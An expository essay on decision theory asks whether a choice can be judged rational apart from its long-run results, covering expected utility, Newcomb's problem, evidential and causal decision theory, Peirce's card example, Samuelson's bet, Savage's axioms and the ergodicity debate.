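# Whether an agent's action can be judged reasonable apart from its long-run success

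## An act, a rule for acting, and a record of results

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on facts the agent does not know. People commonly judge such a choice either by whether it was right given what the agent knew at the time or by how well agents who choose that way fare over many cases. These two standards usually lead to the same verdict, but they differ in a small family of problems, and philosophers have disagreed since the late 1960s about what rationality requires in those problems.

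Suppose Ann accepts a bet on a fair coin. She wins $30 on heads and loses $10 on tails, so she gains $10 on average. The coin lands tails. Ben bets $10 at even money that a fair die will show a six, a bet that loses about $6.67 on average, and he rolls a six. Hardly anyone would tell Ann to bet like Ben next time, even though he won and she lost.

Someone who says that Ann "did well" or "did badly" could mean any of four things. The first is the result, which was bad because she lost $10. The second is her act, meaning this one choice given the information she then had, which was good. The third is her decision procedure, the process by which she arrived at the act. If she took the bet because her horoscope favoured coins, the act was still good, but the same procedure might lead her to take Ben's bet tomorrow. The fourth is her long-run success, the average result of acting in a given way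 over many cases, which depends on which cases are counted. People who accept Ann's bet gain $10 on average, while people who bet by horoscope may average any amount, depending on what their horoscopes favour.

### Criterion and procedure

A criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes an act right or rational, whatever process produced it. Philosophers learned to separate such criteria from procedures for deciding what to do in the debate over utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that does most for total welfare. Critics objected that nobody could follow the theory, because nobody can work out all the consequences of every available act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (the wider family of theories that judge acts by their consequences) replies that this objection mistakes a criterion for a decision procedure. Jeremy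 Bentham wrote in 1789 that he did not expect people to run his calculation before every moral judgement, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick later made similar remarks. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, explicitly distinguished accounts of "right-making characteristics" from "decision-making procedures", and argued that objections from practical difficulty fail because they confuse the two.

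The encyclopedia compares this to investment. Total return is the criterion of a good investment, but the best procedure for getting a good return may still be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about returns. Likewise, if people who try to calculate utilities make serious mistakes, then by the utilitarian criterion they ought not to calculate. Opponents find this self-defeating, or complain that the theory then plays no part in real decisions. Defenders answer that the criterion can still be used to choose among decision procedures. The simplest form of the theory, which *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes, uses one formula as both criterion and decision procedure, but consequentialists need not accept that version.

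The same separation applies to instrumental rationality, which is choosing good means to one's ends, whatever they are. Most of decision theory is about this kind of rationality.

Anyone who states a criterion must also decide whose knowledge counts. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, reasonably believing that it will help, and the teenager dies in a freak bus crash. Utilitarians who go by actual consequences call her act wrong but blameless. Others go by the consequences one could have expected and call it right, but they must still choose between the information an agent had and the information he could easily have had. The two lead to different verdicts on Bob, who feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying enough attention to notice the rot.

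"Should" has at least two senses, one that depends on the facts and one that depends on the agent's information. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates them with ten miners trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises. A rescuer who does not know which shaft they are in has enough sandbags to block only one. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Given the facts, the rescuer should block whichever shaft holds the miners. But if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one leads to five deaths on average, while blocking neither leads to one. A rescuer who wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore block neither, even though that is certain not to be the best action given the facts.

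The standard formula for the information-relative "should" weights each possible result by how likely the agent thinks it is:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) · U(A in Sᵢ)

Here EU(A) is the expected utility of act A, the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, P is the agent's degree of belief, and U measures how much the agent wants the result. In the textbook's example, the agent has found a mushroom and is 80 per cent confident that it is an edible paddy straw rather than a lethal death cap. Eating it has utility +1 if it is edible and −100 if it is not, and going hungry has utility −1. The expected utility of eating is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−100) = −19.2, so the agent should go hungry, even though eating would most likely turn out well.

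### Why the standards normally agree

It takes one line of algebra to connect this way of judging acts with the long-run record. Call one run of an agent in the world a deployment, and suppose for simplicity that each deployment contains one choice. Let i stand for an information state, meaning everything the agent has to go on when choosing. A policy π is a complete assignment of acts to information states, so π(i) is what the agent does in i. Let P(i) be the share of deployments in which i comes up, and Q(i, a) the average result of act a in those deployments. The average result of the policy over all deployments is then

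V(π) = Σᵢ P(i) · Q(i, π(i))

Each term of the sum depends on just one part of the policy, the act it picks in one information state. If the agent switches from act a to a better act b in state i, the total rises by P(i) · [Q(i, b) − Q(i, a)] and the other terms don't change. The policy with the highest average is therefore the one that picks the best act in each information state that ever comes up. So an agent that considers only its current choice, and gets each one right, also ends up with the best record.

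The mushroom example illustrates this. Suppose that in half of all deployments an expert has confirmed that the mushroom is edible, and in the other half the agent has only its 80 per cent estimate that it is. Always eating averages 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−19.2) = −9.1. Never eating averages −1. Eating only the confirmed mushrooms averages 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0. This is the best possible policy, and it consists of the best act in each state.

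The algebra rests on three conditions.

1. The situations do not depend on the agent's policy. Both P(i) and the hidden facts behind Q(i, a) have to stay the same whichever policy the agent has.
2. The results simply add up. A gambler who restakes his whole fortune on every toss violates this, because his results multiply and one loss wipes out all the earlier gains. So does a mushroom picker whose one bad meal ends the series.
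3. Judge and agent use the same information. If 999 in 1,000 of the mushrooms in this wood are in fact edible, eating averages about +0.9, and a judge who knows the figure will find that the cautious agent's policy does worse than eating everything. The agent, at 80 per cent, still chose well by its own lights.

Breaches of the third condition are common and not very puzzling. For example, a doctor recommends a vaccination that kills one child in a million, and the child who receives it dies. Someone who knew that in advance would have advised against it, but existing theories of rationality can describe the case. The first condition has raised far more problems.

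### Newcomb's problem

Mushrooms grow the same way whoever is going to pick them, but in some cases the agent's way of choosing does affect the situation. The physicist William Newcomb thought of such a case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) present this version in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

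| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is that this act dominates taking only the opaque one, meaning that it leads to a better result in every state. The predictor has already acted, so the million is either in the opaque box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds an imagined friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice is better for the agent. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow her advice without looking at the signal. The agent therefore knows that, in the sense of "should" that depends on the facts, the agent should take both boxes. In the miners problem, by contrast, the rescuer has no idea what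 a fully informed adviser would recommend.

The case for taking one box is the record. Of the agents who take only the opaque box, 90 per cent find it full, for an average of 0.9 · $1,000,000 = $900,000. Those who take both average 0.1 · $1,001,000 + 0.9 · $1,000 = $101,000. Nor does the argument need a predictor anywhere near that good. As many readers worked out when they wrote to *Scientific American* about the problem, one box has the higher average as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. (The 90 per cent has to mean that 90 per cent of those who take one box were forecast to do so, and likewise for those who take two. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with pointing out that a predictor whose forecasts of one box come true 90 per cent of the time need not satisfy this.)

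Two theories of rational choice grew up around the conflict. On evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational act is the one that is the best news about the result. The agent weights each state by its probability conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A in Sᵢ)

With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, this formula gives $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so on the usual reading EDT favours one box. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has any evidence about the forecast that its choice could provide. If so, EDT also favours taking both boxes.

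On causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one expected to cause the best result. There are several formulations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats them as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold. David Lewis's version of 1981 runs

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(A in Kᵢ)

where each Kᵢ is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what it does now. The probabilities are no longer conditional on the act. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth q · $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q · $1,000,000 + $1,000. Both boxes win by $1,000 whatever q is.

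Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states do not depend on the acts. A student who reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in either case she will have had more fun by not studying, has made a mistake, because whether she passes depends on whether she studies. Her mistake does not by itself give us grounds to dismiss the dominance argument about the opaque box, because "depend" can mean two things. The box's contents depend on the agent's choice in the sense that the choice is evidence about them, but nothing the agent does now will change them.

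Nozick used an example to argue that only the causal sense matters, and he repeated it in 1974 when he went through readers' letters for Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A man knows that his father was either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who did not. The gene for the disease also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The man would slightly prefer to be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because that choice would be evidence that T was his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since the choice of career cannot change who the father was. The example supports CDT's way of handling probabilities. But Nozick warned that it does not settle Newcomb's problem, because whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

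The same structure appears in more ordinary cases. Two suspects, questioned separately, each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Confessing dominates for anyone who cares only about their own sentence. Suppose the suspects think so much alike that each is 80 per cent confident the other will make the same choice. The expected sentence under the evidential formula is 0.8 · 5 = 4 years for confessing and 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 8 = 2.4 years for silence. Confessing is still better under the causal formula, because neither suspect can influence the other.

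One reader, Stephen Weiss, suggested to *Scientific American* that the argument for one box maximises expectation while the argument for two maximises correct decision. Nozick objected that this did not explain why the correct decision should not be the one that maximises expectation. The algebra gives part of an explanation. Everyone who faces the boxes has the same information, so the sum for V(π) has a single term, and the hidden fact within that term varies with the policy. The opaque box is full in 90 per cent of deployments for an agent whose policy is to take one box, and in 10 per cent for an agent whose policy is to take two. CDT's formula holds the contents fixed when comparing the acts, whereas the long-run average lets them vary with the policy. The economist William Bamberger made nearly this point in his own letter, complaining that defenders of one box compare the average winnings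 of two groups of people instead of the two payoffs open to one person.

The dispute over whether riches show rationality is about whether comparing the groups is a mistake or exactly what a rational agent should do. Schmidtz and Wright's answer depends on what the agent knows. They would take one box if they knew only the two averages, and both boxes if they knew that the choice had no causal effect on the contents. Everyone in the dispute accepts the arithmetic, but they disagree about the criterion of rightness. A further question is whether there are any facts that could make a criterion correct. Normative realism is the view that some claims about what an agent should do are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and normative anti-realism is the view that none are.

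## The single choice and the long run (from 1878)

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had found a difficulty between the two standards before Newcomb's problem, using only playing cards instead of a very unusual predictor. In "The Doctrine of Chances" (1878), he imagined a man who must draw one card from either a pack of twenty-five red cards and one black or a pack of twenty-five black cards and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery, so he will never get a second draw. Peirce thought it folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack, but he found it hard to say why.

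Peirce's trouble came from defining the probability of an inference as the proportion of cases in which inferences of that kind lead from true premises to a true conclusion. On this definition, a 25/26 chance of red means that about 96 per cent of a long series of such draws come out red. A single draw is either red or black, so no proportion applies to it. If the man chooses the mostly red pack and draws its one black card, he can say that he acted in accordance with reason, but Peirce thought this would only show that "his reason was absolutely worthless". If he draws a red card, he can only call it a happy accident.

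Peirce rejected the reply that the man takes many other risks in his life, and that a habit of choosing the likelier result will succeed over all of them. A life contains a finite number of risks, so their average result may not match the probabilities, and the whole life is just a larger single case. Living for ever would not help a gambler either. Suppose he stakes $1 and doubles his stake after every loss, so that his first win always leaves him $1 ahead. With $1,023 he can cover ten losses in a row. On a fair coin he has one chance in 1,024 of losing all ten, and if he keeps repeating the system he will eventually do so. Peirce said that an insurance company, too, will eventually meet losses it cannot cover.

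Peirce saw only one solution, that the man must care about more than his own fate. If he cares equally about everyone who ever takes a risk of this kind, his draw belongs to a series with no fixed end, and choosing the mostly red pack is the best policy for that series. Peirce concluded that logic requires people to identify their interests with those of an unlimited community, which includes any beings we could ever come into intellectual contact with. His model was the soldier who runs at a wall, knowing that he will probably be shot, because the fort will fall if the whole regiment does the same. Peirce did not require everyone to feel as the soldier does, only to recognise that his reasoning is sound and choose as he would. Nobody can know that the community will last for ever, so Peirce asked only that people hope it will.

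Hilary Putnam objected in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987) that this misdescribes the man's reason for choosing. He wants to avoid everlasting woe himself. Even if he cares little about strangers with cards to draw, it would be unreasonable of him to pick the mostly black pack. Putnam concluded that people have a basic obligation to be reasonable, which they cannot derive from expectations about the long run or from concern for anyone's welfare. The objection seems right if only because the last person alive, who has no community left to identify with, should still choose the mostly red pack. But Putnam's answer gives no further reason to someone who asks why it is reasonable to bet on the likelier card.

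### What the law of large numbers supports

Many people would still defend the choice with the higher expected value by pointing to its long-run results, and a theorem seems to support them. The law of large numbers concerns a bet that someone repeats under the same conditions, with each result independent of the others. Let μ be the expected gain from one bet and X̄ₙ the average gain over n bets. For any margin ε, however small,

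P(|X̄ₙ − μ| < ε) → 1 as n → ∞

A person who always takes the option with the higher expectation will, over enough choices, almost certainly end up with a better average than someone who takes the other options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists long-run arguments as one of two ways to justify maximising expected utility to readers who do not simply accept the rule as a basic principle of rationality. Philosophers also use the long run against theories that permit extra caution about risk. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, describes the argument that each decision is one of a very long sequence, over which the cautious theories lead to nearly the same choices as a risk-neutral theory, so one might as well accept the risk-neutral theory, which is simpler.

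The theorem guarantees nothing about the first case or the first hundred. Suppose a lottery sells $1 tickets that each have a one-in-a-million chance of winning $2,000,000. A ticket is worth $2 on average, twice its price. Someone who buys one every day for 27 years has about a 99 per cent chance of winning nothing and losing about $10,000. The average reliably predicts a buyer's return only over many millions of tickets, far more than anyone could buy at one a day.

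Even for a person with millions of choices ahead, the argument assumes part of what it is meant to prove. The theorem shows only that a good average is very probable. She lives through only one such series, so to act on the theorem she must already accept the principle Peirce was trying to justify for a single card, that it is reasonable to rely on what is very probable in a case that happens once.

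### One bet or a hundred

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if he was right and losing $100 if he was wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets.

The colleague's preference is understandable, but Samuelson thought he had misunderstood the law of large numbers. One bet has an expected gain of $50 and an even chance of a loss. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and only about a 0.04 per cent chance of a loss, because he comes out ahead if he wins at least 34 of them. But the risks do not cancel out. The most he can lose rises from $100 to $10,000, and the standard deviation of his total winnings, the usual measure of spread, rises from $150 to $1,500. His chance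 of a loss falls because the expected gain grows faster than the spread.

Samuelson then proved that if a person maximises expected utility and would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring her to, she must also refuse the series. The proof works backwards. Suppose she has made 99 of 100 bets. Whatever she has won or lost, by assumption she would rather not make the last one, so she prefers 99 bets to 100. The same reasoning removes the 99th bet, then the 98th, until none are left.

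This can hold even with such good odds. Suppose someone's utility has a ceiling, and every $100 she gains halves her distance from it, while every $100 she loses doubles that distance. One of Samuelson's bets leaves her at either a quarter or twice her present distance, for an average of ½ · 0.25 + ½ · 2 = 1.125. This makes her worse off on average, so she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth. Over a hundred bets, her expected distance grows by a factor of 1.125¹⁰⁰, or about 130,000. She almost certainly gains money, but the rare losses reduce her utility so much that they outweigh the likely gains.

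Few people have preferences like that, and the theorem does not cover everyone who refuses a single bet. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be worth accepting if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth. If the colleague counts each dollar below his present wealth four times as heavily as each dollar above it, one bet is worth ½ · 200 − ½ · 4 · 100 = −100 to him. Two bets are worth −50, three +37.50, and a hundred almost 5,000. Samuelson reports that his colleague would also have refused two bets, so these numbers fit everything the colleague told him. The colleague's answer was not necessarily a mistake, even by the standard of expected utility, but it depended on his preferences and not just on the law of averages. Ross (1999) notes in *Adding Risks* that some behavioural economists think it wrong-headed to refuse a long series of good bets out of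 faith in expected utility theory.

Samuelson showed that the colleague can end up with circular preferences if he instead always chooses the option more likely to leave him better off. Let X be a 51 per cent chance of gaining $1 and a 49 per cent chance of losing $100. Let Y be no bet, and let Z be a 51 per cent chance of losing $1 and a 49 per cent chance of gaining $100. Under this rule, he prefers X to Y and Y to Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z gives the better result unless X gains $1 and Z loses $1, which has a probability of only 26 per cent. He therefore also prefers Z to X.

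Samuelson suggested that the colleague really wanted to divide his risk. A hundred bets of $2 against $1 have the same expected gain ($50) and maximum loss ($100) as the original bet, but only a 0.04 per cent chance of any loss. Insurance works the same way. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. If it doubles the number of its owners too, each owner's largest possible loss stays the same and becomes less likely.

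### A standard that mentions no repetition

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability" (written in 1926), and the statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), justified expected utility from a person's preferences among gambles she might face only once, without appealing to a long series of gambles. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, stress that these justifications involve no averages over persons or time.

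Ramsey needed a way to measure beliefs and desires separately, although choices depend on both. He started with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, such as that a certain coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a book, but does not mind whether she gets the holiday on heads and the book on tails or the other way round. She must then be equally confident of heads and tails. If she is also indifferent between a concert for certain and this gamble, the concert's utility lies halfway between the other two. With the book at 0 and the holiday at 1, the concert has utility 0.5. Further comparisons fill in the scale, and the scale can then be used to measure her other beliefs. If a dinner has utility 0.25, and she is indifferent between the dinner for certain and a gamble that gives her the holiday if it rains and the book if it does not, her degree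 of belief in rain is

P(rain) = (0.25 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 0.25

Savage turned this approach into a full representation theorem. He stated seven axioms about preferences, including that a person can rank any two acts and that she prefers A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all seven chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with definite degrees of belief and utilities.

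This lets us judge the choice of Peirce's man without appealing to any community. If his degrees of belief match the proportions of cards, the expected utility of the mostly red pack exceeds that of the other by (24/26) · [U(happiness) − U(woe)], which is positive for any finite utilities that rank happiness above woe. Infinite utilities would make the formula useless here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to the theory, along with incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

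But the axioms do not require his beliefs to match the proportions of cards in each pack. A man who feels sure that he will draw whichever colour is rarer can satisfy all seven axioms and still choose the mostly black pack. Savage's theorem does not supply the further principle needed to criticise him, that known proportions should guide a person's confidence in a single case.

The axioms are also open to dispute. The most controversial is the sure-thing principle, under which states where two acts have the same result should not affect which act a person prefers. The economist Maurice Allais devised a well-known counterexample, which can be set up as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

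| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is certain to make them rich, and prefer D to C, because the chances of winning are about equal and D's prize is much larger. But A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where A matches C and B matches D. Anyone who accepts the sure-thing principle and prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. No assignment of utilities fits both common preferences. Defenders of the axiom conclude that people with these preferences are making a mistake, and critics that it can be rational to care about certainty. The theorem cannot settle this dispute, because the axiom is one of its premises.

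Savage's axioms also leave the choice of utilities almost entirely to the agent. She can satisfy them whether she values every extra dollar equally or values each one less as she gets richer. Over a long series of bets, agents with these different utilities can end up with very different fortunes.

### A bet that multiplies wealth

Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, discuss a gambler whose wealth rises by 50 per cent if a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40 per cent if it lands tails. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. If every gambler starts with $1,000, the mean after 100 rounds is $1,000 · 1.05¹⁰⁰, or over $131,000. The median gambler has had 50 heads and 50 tails, and is left with $1,000 · (1.5 · 0.6)⁵⁰ = $1,000 · 0.9⁵⁰, or about $5.

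Only about 14 per cent of gamblers end up ahead, and about 1 per cent end up above the mean. More than half of the mean comes from those who toss at least 71 heads, roughly one gambler in 62,000. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) also attributes the rising average to a few people becoming extremely rich while almost everyone else has next to nothing.

"Average success" therefore has two meanings here. Averaged over many agents at a given time, wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. For one agent over a long time, it shrinks by about 5 per cent a round, because each pair of one head and one tail multiplies wealth by 0.9. The law of large numbers applies to the logarithm of wealth, because each round multiplies wealth and so adds to its logarithm. The logarithm's average change per round is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053. Peters and his colleagues call a quantity ergodic if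 its average over agents equals its average over time. If the gambler instead won $50 or lost $40 each round regardless of her wealth, both averages would be a gain of $5 a round.

The size of the stake also matters. The following results are for a gambler who bets the same share of her wealth on each of 100 tosses.

| Share of wealth staked | Mean final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
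| None | 1 | 1 |
| One quarter | 3.46 | 1.86 |
| All | 131.5 | 0.005 |

Staking everything gives the highest mean, but staking a quarter gives the fastest growth over time. The rule for finding the stake that maximises long-run growth dates from the 1950s and is called the Kelly criterion.

Peters holds that an agent should choose according to how her wealth would grow over time. He argues that a gambler cannot spend the average wealth of all the other gamblers, so that average is irrelevant to her unless they share their winnings. Peters and Adamou propose that an agent should choose the process that, after a long enough time, will almost certainly leave her with more wealth than any alternative. They object that a person who maximises expected utility can be practically guaranteed to lose utility over time. Their mathematics also shows when the two approaches agree. Someone who maximises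 growth acts as if her utility were proportional to wealth when her wealth changes by adding and subtracting, and as if it were the logarithm of wealth when her wealth changes by multiplying.

If two gamblers toss separate coins and split their combined wealth equally after every round, their long-run loss falls to about 0.2 per cent a round. With three gamblers it becomes a gain of about 1.6 per cent. Sharing makes no difference if they all bet on the same toss. An agent who cares about the community's total wealth, counting every dollar equally, also has a reason to judge bets by their mean outcome even if nobody shares, so Peirce's selfless logician would take more risk than one might expect.

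The economists reply that Peters has misread the theory he attacks. Doctor and colleagues point out that expected utility ranks uncertain prospects, including those a person faces only once. The theory doesn't require anyone to receive the expected value, and it doesn't assume that averages over agents and over time agree. It also doesn't imply that everyone should take the bet. A person with logarithmic utility stakes a quarter of her wealth, as Peters recommends, while a person who values every dollar equally stakes everything, knowing that she will probably lose nearly all of it. Ross observes that making growth the sole standard amounts to calling every utility function except the logarithm irrational. Peters would need an argument for that. It doesn't follow from the fact that one agent rarely attains the mean, since the person who stakes everything may accept this fact and still want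 the small chance of enormous wealth.

Peters's supporters also cite an experiment by Meder and colleagues. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* found that people's choices resembled logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and came closer to linear utility when gambles added to it. Doctor and colleagues objected to an early version of the study because its analysis treated each of 312 rounds as a separate choice with its own payoff, although participants received only a final sum based on ten randomly selected rounds. The dispute here is about how people should choose, which even a flawless experiment on their actual choices would not address.

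Doctor and colleagues also give a case in which maximising growth seems plainly wrong. Someone has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Under process A, every round divides her wealth by 1,000, so she is certain to end with less than a cent. Under process B, each round has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out practically everything, multiplying her wealth by 10 to the power of −200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. B gives her a better than 99.9 per cent chance of $10 million, but its rare loss is so extreme that A has the higher average growth rate. Peters can answer that his criterion concerns the long run, and that over 100,000 rounds B would almost certainly leave her with even less than A. But she has only three rounds, and almost anyone in her position would choose B.

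## The objection that rational choosers end up poorer (from 1969)

People who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem average $900,000, compared with $101,000 for people who take both. One-boxers, who favour taking only the opaque box, have cited this gap against two-boxers since the first debates about the problem. They taunted Lewis by asking why he wasn't rich if he was so smart, and his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gave the objection its name.

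A poor result alone would prove little, since Ann lost money on a good bet, but two-boxers can foresee that they will end up poorer. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes Arif Ahmed and Huw Price's version of the objection in order to attack it. They argue that taking one box has the higher average return, and everyone can see that it does, so it foreseeably does better. CDT therefore commits its followers to the option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

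### The reply that the million was never on offer

Two-boxers accept that they end up poorer on average but deny that choosing badly is the cause. A two-boxer usually faces an empty opaque box, so the $1,000 she gets is the most she could have got. A one-boxer usually has $1,001,000 in front of him and leaves $1,000 of it behind. Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, concluded that if a very good predictor richly rewards the irrational choices she foresees, irrational people will be rich. Lewis likewise wrote that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say "pre-rewarded", because the predictor acts first and the irrational choice does not cause the reward.

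Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this reply with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue and Green, named for their eye color, play every month. Blue takes only the opaque box and usually makes $1,000,000, while Green takes both boxes and usually makes $1,000. Blue is much richer, but nobody would conclude that he is wise to leave $1,000 behind every month. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan to check for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with that property get rich for the same reason blue-eyed people do in the variant.

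The example shows that a person's riches can come from her opportunities and not from her choices. It doesn't show that this happens in Newcomb's problem, because a one-boxer can accept the verdict on Blue and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. As Wells notes, players in the example know their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no evidence about the box, and EDT also favours taking both. Newcomb's players don't know what their scans showed, so their choice can give them such evidence.

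Lewis did not think his reply would defeat one-boxers. He considered whether they must at least admit that a predictor could knowingly enrich irrational people, whichever standard of rationality is correct, and concluded with regret that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that she will now leave the million only for people she predicts will make the choice that is irrational according to EDT. Taking one box means giving up $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000, so EDT counts it as irrational only if it raises the probability of the million by less than 0.001. But if taking one box were irrational, the announcement would make it almost conclusive evidence of the million, and so it would be rational. The same contradiction follows if taking both boxes is the irrational choice.

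Nobody can set up such a game, so followers of EDT can never be in Lewis's position of expecting, when they choose, that the irrational act will bring riches and the rational act will not. Lewis called the result a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently go on thinking that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, and one-boxers that they prove a great deal. Terry Horgan, who favours one box, also thinks that the objection leaves the dispute unresolved.

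### A million in plain view

Gibbard and Harper also argued from a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put a million dollars in the left box only if she forecast that the player would leave the $1,000 in the other. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* retells the case in a dialogue between two game-show contestants, Erica, who takes one box in Newcomb's original problem, and Chloe, who takes both. In the transparent game, both found the left box empty. A third contestant, Fred, saw a million dollars in his left box and took only that box.

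Erica and Chloe agree that Fred made a mistake. In the transparent game, followers of both CDT and EDT take both boxes, because a player who can see what is in the box learns nothing more about it from her choice. Yet people who leave the $1,000 whatever they see average $900,000, while followers of either theory average $101,000. If being richer were a sign of rationality, the transparent game would count against EDT as much as Newcomb's problem counts against CDT.

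Erica gives an answer that Ahmed defended in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). People may compare their winnings only if they face the same choice, which requires that they have the same options, evidence, degrees of belief and desires. Fred saw a million and Erica saw an empty box, so his being richer does not make her irrational. Erica and Chloe had the same evidence in the original game, so their winnings can be compared.

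The rule gives the right verdict on the transparent game when it compares people who see the same thing. Those who see a million and take both boxes leave with $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and those who see an empty box and take both leave with $1,000 rather than nothing. But two-boxers want to make the same comparison in the original game, between people who have the same amount in front of them. Ahmed therefore needs a reason to compare players who know the same things rather than players whose boxes contain the same amounts. He has a fairly good one, since nobody can act on a difference she cannot detect, and the "should" that depends on information ignores such differences. Schmidtz and Wright agree that the averages stop mattering once the opaque box becomes transparent.

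The rule does less well in a version that Wells discusses, in which players may look inside the opaque box before choosing but must pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and will probably get only $1,000. If she doesn't look, she will take one box and probably get a million. Looking would earn her $101,000 on average and not looking $900,000, so she will pay any fee up to $799,000 to avoid free information. Someone who looks and takes only the opaque box whatever she sees also averages $900,000 but pays no fee, so she ends up richer than the follower of EDT.

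Wells does not treat this as a refutation of EDT. Its followers still do better than followers of CDT, and the person who looks and leaves the thousand has her money because the predictor favoured her, as Blue had his because the observer favoured him. But Ahmed can't dismiss the comparison by saying that the players have seen different things, so he would have to say that they already differ in what they expect themselves to do next.

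### Money held and money earned

Chloe thinks that there must be some connection between choosing rationally and making money, and much of Gallow's dialogue is her search for one. She and Erica both use the average return of an act over a long series of plays, but they disagree about which series to use. Let K stand for a way things might be that the player's act does not influence, such as the million being in the box. The average return of act A in the long run that someone who chooses B expects to face is

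R(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) · V(A in K)

where the sum runs over every K, and V is the money that A brings in K. In Newcomb's problem this gives four figures.

| | Long run a one-boxer expects (box full 90% of the time) | Long run a two-boxer expects (box full 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 she makes in her long run with the $101,000 Chloe makes in hers. Chloe thinks this comparison is unfair, because Erica's long run contains far more money. She proposes to judge a choice by whether the other option would have earned more in the chooser's own long run. Two-boxing passes this test, because it earns $101,000 in the long run a two-boxer expects, where one-boxing would earn $100,000. One-boxing fails, because two-boxing would earn $1,000 more in the long run a one-boxer expects.

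This first proposal fails in another game. The players must choose between a black door and a white door. The predictor, who is right 80 per cent of the time, has put $100 behind whichever door she predicted they would not choose. Someone who always chooses black finds the money 20 per cent of the time, for an average of $20. Choosing white in those same games would have averaged $80. So black is irrational by Chloe's test, and white is irrational for the same reason. William Harper accepted that such a game has no rational choice, but Chloe would prefer to avoid that conclusion.

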